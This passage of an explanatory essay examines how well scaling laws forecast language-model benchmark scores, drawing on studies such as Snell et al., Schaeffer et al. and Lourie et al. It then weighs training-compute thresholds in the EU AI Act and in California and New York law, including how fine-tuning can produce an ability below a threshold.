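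In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, reducing the loss by 0.1, from 2.2 to 2.1, takes nearly twice the parameters. A forecast with an error of 0.1 could therefore count as a success and still be wrong by about as much as the lead it gave on the last two tests, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta hadn't trained a model that large. The forecast assumes the larger model would be trained on the same text, which reportedly wasn't chosen with programming in mind.

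They say they don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It may speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that is already there. The forecast works equally well either way, as long as the pattern continues.

### Why many forecasts fail

Scale can affect a model steadily and still predict its test scores poorly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the correlation between scale and scores weakens. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute within a family.

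They began with the probability a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share of questions above 0.75 dropped to about 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed options and rescaled them to add up to 1. It fell again when they marked answers as right or wrong.

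The correlation is lost because of the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it gives each of three wrong options 0.2, but gets it wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict how a larger model will divide its probability among the wrong options, which varies much less regularly with compute. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) removed some jumps by using the Brier score, but this score didn't restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong options. These variations don't cancel out over many questions either.

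Other failures come from the choice of tests and text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate.

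Two research groups used ten of the same tasks, and on three of them the trends looked different. On a common-sense test, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two groups had used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options. On another test, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The Apple results are compatible with this count. Krajewski and colleagues used one controlled series of models and a formula that allows for S-shaped curves, and they included only scores clearly above guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe how forecasts performed under common practice, and say that better techniques might make such forecasts reliable.

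One such technique is more careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many different settings, such as learning rates. When they tried four settings at each size, the usual scaling law for loss didn't appear. It was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. This is because small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

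A developer who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of a near-best small model and a 73% chance of a near-best larger one. Equal tuning effort at each size makes small models look worse than they could be, which exaggerates the effect of size. This would mislead anyone trying to isolate the effect of parameter count, but it matters less to a developer who will tune the next model in the same way.

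### Forecasts for a different recipe

A correlation that holds within one model family often fails in another. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves relating loss to accuracy on 66 tasks and applied them to new training runs. The errors were about four times as large on models with a different architecture, size range and training text as on runs that differed only in their random seed.

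They then trained a small neural network to forecast the scores. Its inputs are a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 pieces of text, instead of the average. Its average error over the rest of the run was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the fitted curves, even though the researchers had given the curves the true future loss. The network contains no theory of what causes a score to rise. It does better partly because the start of a run reflects the training recipe, including parts that nobody has recorded.

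Loss predicts performance even less well when models have had different kinds of post-training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult tests. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the scores, where 1 would mean the same order. They then had each model read worked solutions to the test problems and recorded, for instance, how often its most probable next token matched the solution. A weighted combination of such measurements had a correlation of 0.81 on tests that were not used to choose the weights. With only 18 models, that figure could change a good deal in another sample, but it suggests that forecasters comparing models with different post-training should measure something closer to the task.

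Knowing part of the mechanism behind an ability may also help with forecasting. Baherwani and colleagues copied an attention pattern from a later stage of training into an earlier copy of the same model, which then showed the ability early. A forecaster might therefore watch for such patterns. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports trying this in small models. Some were trained on artificial text that rewarded an early part of the mechanism on its own. That part formed in all ten runs where the ability couldn't develop, which produced ten false alarms. A rule that required more of the mechanism produced none. This single-author preprint covers only abilities whose mechanism is already known.

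### What the laws say

The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any such model with high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

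The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The amendments postponed many duties for high-risk systems but, as the National Law Review reports, did not delay those for general-purpose models. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10^25 as the compute threshold.

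California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's law counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its definition of a frontier model includes the threshold, so the law doesn't cover models below it, however capable they are. Misclassifications are easier to correct under the EU's rule, which treats its threshold as a presumption.

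By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a dense model with 70 billion parameters would cross the EU's compute threshold after about 24 trillion training tokens and California's after about 240 trillion. Training GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of the EU threshold, and training the largest PaLM model used about a quarter.

### A filter and a limit need different premises

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents compute as an initial filter that selects models for closer attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view, noting that compute is relatively easy to measure. But it calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, further removed from risk than measured abilities are, so it rejects compute as the basis for high-stakes decisions such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

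*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that developers know the planned compute before training a model, but often discover its dangerous abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it. This favours a compute threshold, although regulating the abilities themselves would be more direct. A threshold also exempts most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

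A legal compute threshold is a filter, so it needs only a correlation between compute and danger. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold. Ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, and nine of those are above the threshold. Regulators who examine only the 20 models above it check 2% of the total and find 90% of the dangerous ones. This holds whether compute made those nine models dangerous or the companies that could afford it also had better training text.

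The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against legal compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will miss risky models. Someone can agree with her and still believe that more compute causes any given training recipe to produce a more capable model, because recipes differ and improve.

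| Argument | Premise about compute |
|---|---|
| Regulators should examine the models above a line | Most dangerous models are above it, for whatever reason |
| Compute is useful because developers know it before training | The same correlation will hold for models that nobody has trained yet |
| A threshold spares small companies | Compute is expensive; no link with behaviour is needed |
| A fixed threshold will miss risky models (Hooker) | The correlation changes as recipes change |
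| A cap on compute would prevent a dangerous ability | Developers under the cap couldn't get the ability in another way |

Only the last argument needs a causal claim about behaviour, and that claim has to be strong. Even if extra compute helps to produce an ability, a cap on compute would fail if developers could use better data instead. The cap might still delay the ability if developers took several years to find that data.

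A legal compute threshold can weaken the correlation that justified it. Developers who want to avoid the additional duties have a reason to stay just below the threshold and improve their models by other means. To know how much the correlation would weaken, regulators would have to know how easily other improvements can replace compute, which is a causal question.

### How a threshold can miss an ability

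Snell and colleagues' models provide a small example. A regulator might want to examine every OpenLLaMA model that can beat guessing on MMLU. Without fine-tuning, the first one to do so had used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the 3-billion-parameter model had used about 2 × 10^22 and still scored at chance. A threshold of 4 × 10^22 would separate the two.

A developer then fine-tunes the smaller model on about 14,000 MMLU questions, and it starts to beat guessing on other questions from the same test. If the questions average 100 tokens, one pass through them takes

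6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^6) ≈ 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP,

about a millionth of what the model had already used. The model now has the ability at about half the compute of the line. Adding the fine-tuning to the total, as California's law would, makes no practical difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the MMLU threshold seventeenfold in a similar way.

Better training text can also shift the point at which an ability appears. The second version of OpenLLaMA differed from the first only in its training text, and it began to score above chance on MMLU at a higher loss, measured on the same web pages for both versions. That ability is harmless, but a threshold set for a dangerous one could fail for the same reasons.

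The threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. In about 15 months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25. Their range is so wide that this drop could take seven months or never happen.

Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up. If they cut it sixfold each year, the EU's figure would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover many of the smaller developers that a compute threshold is supposed to exempt.
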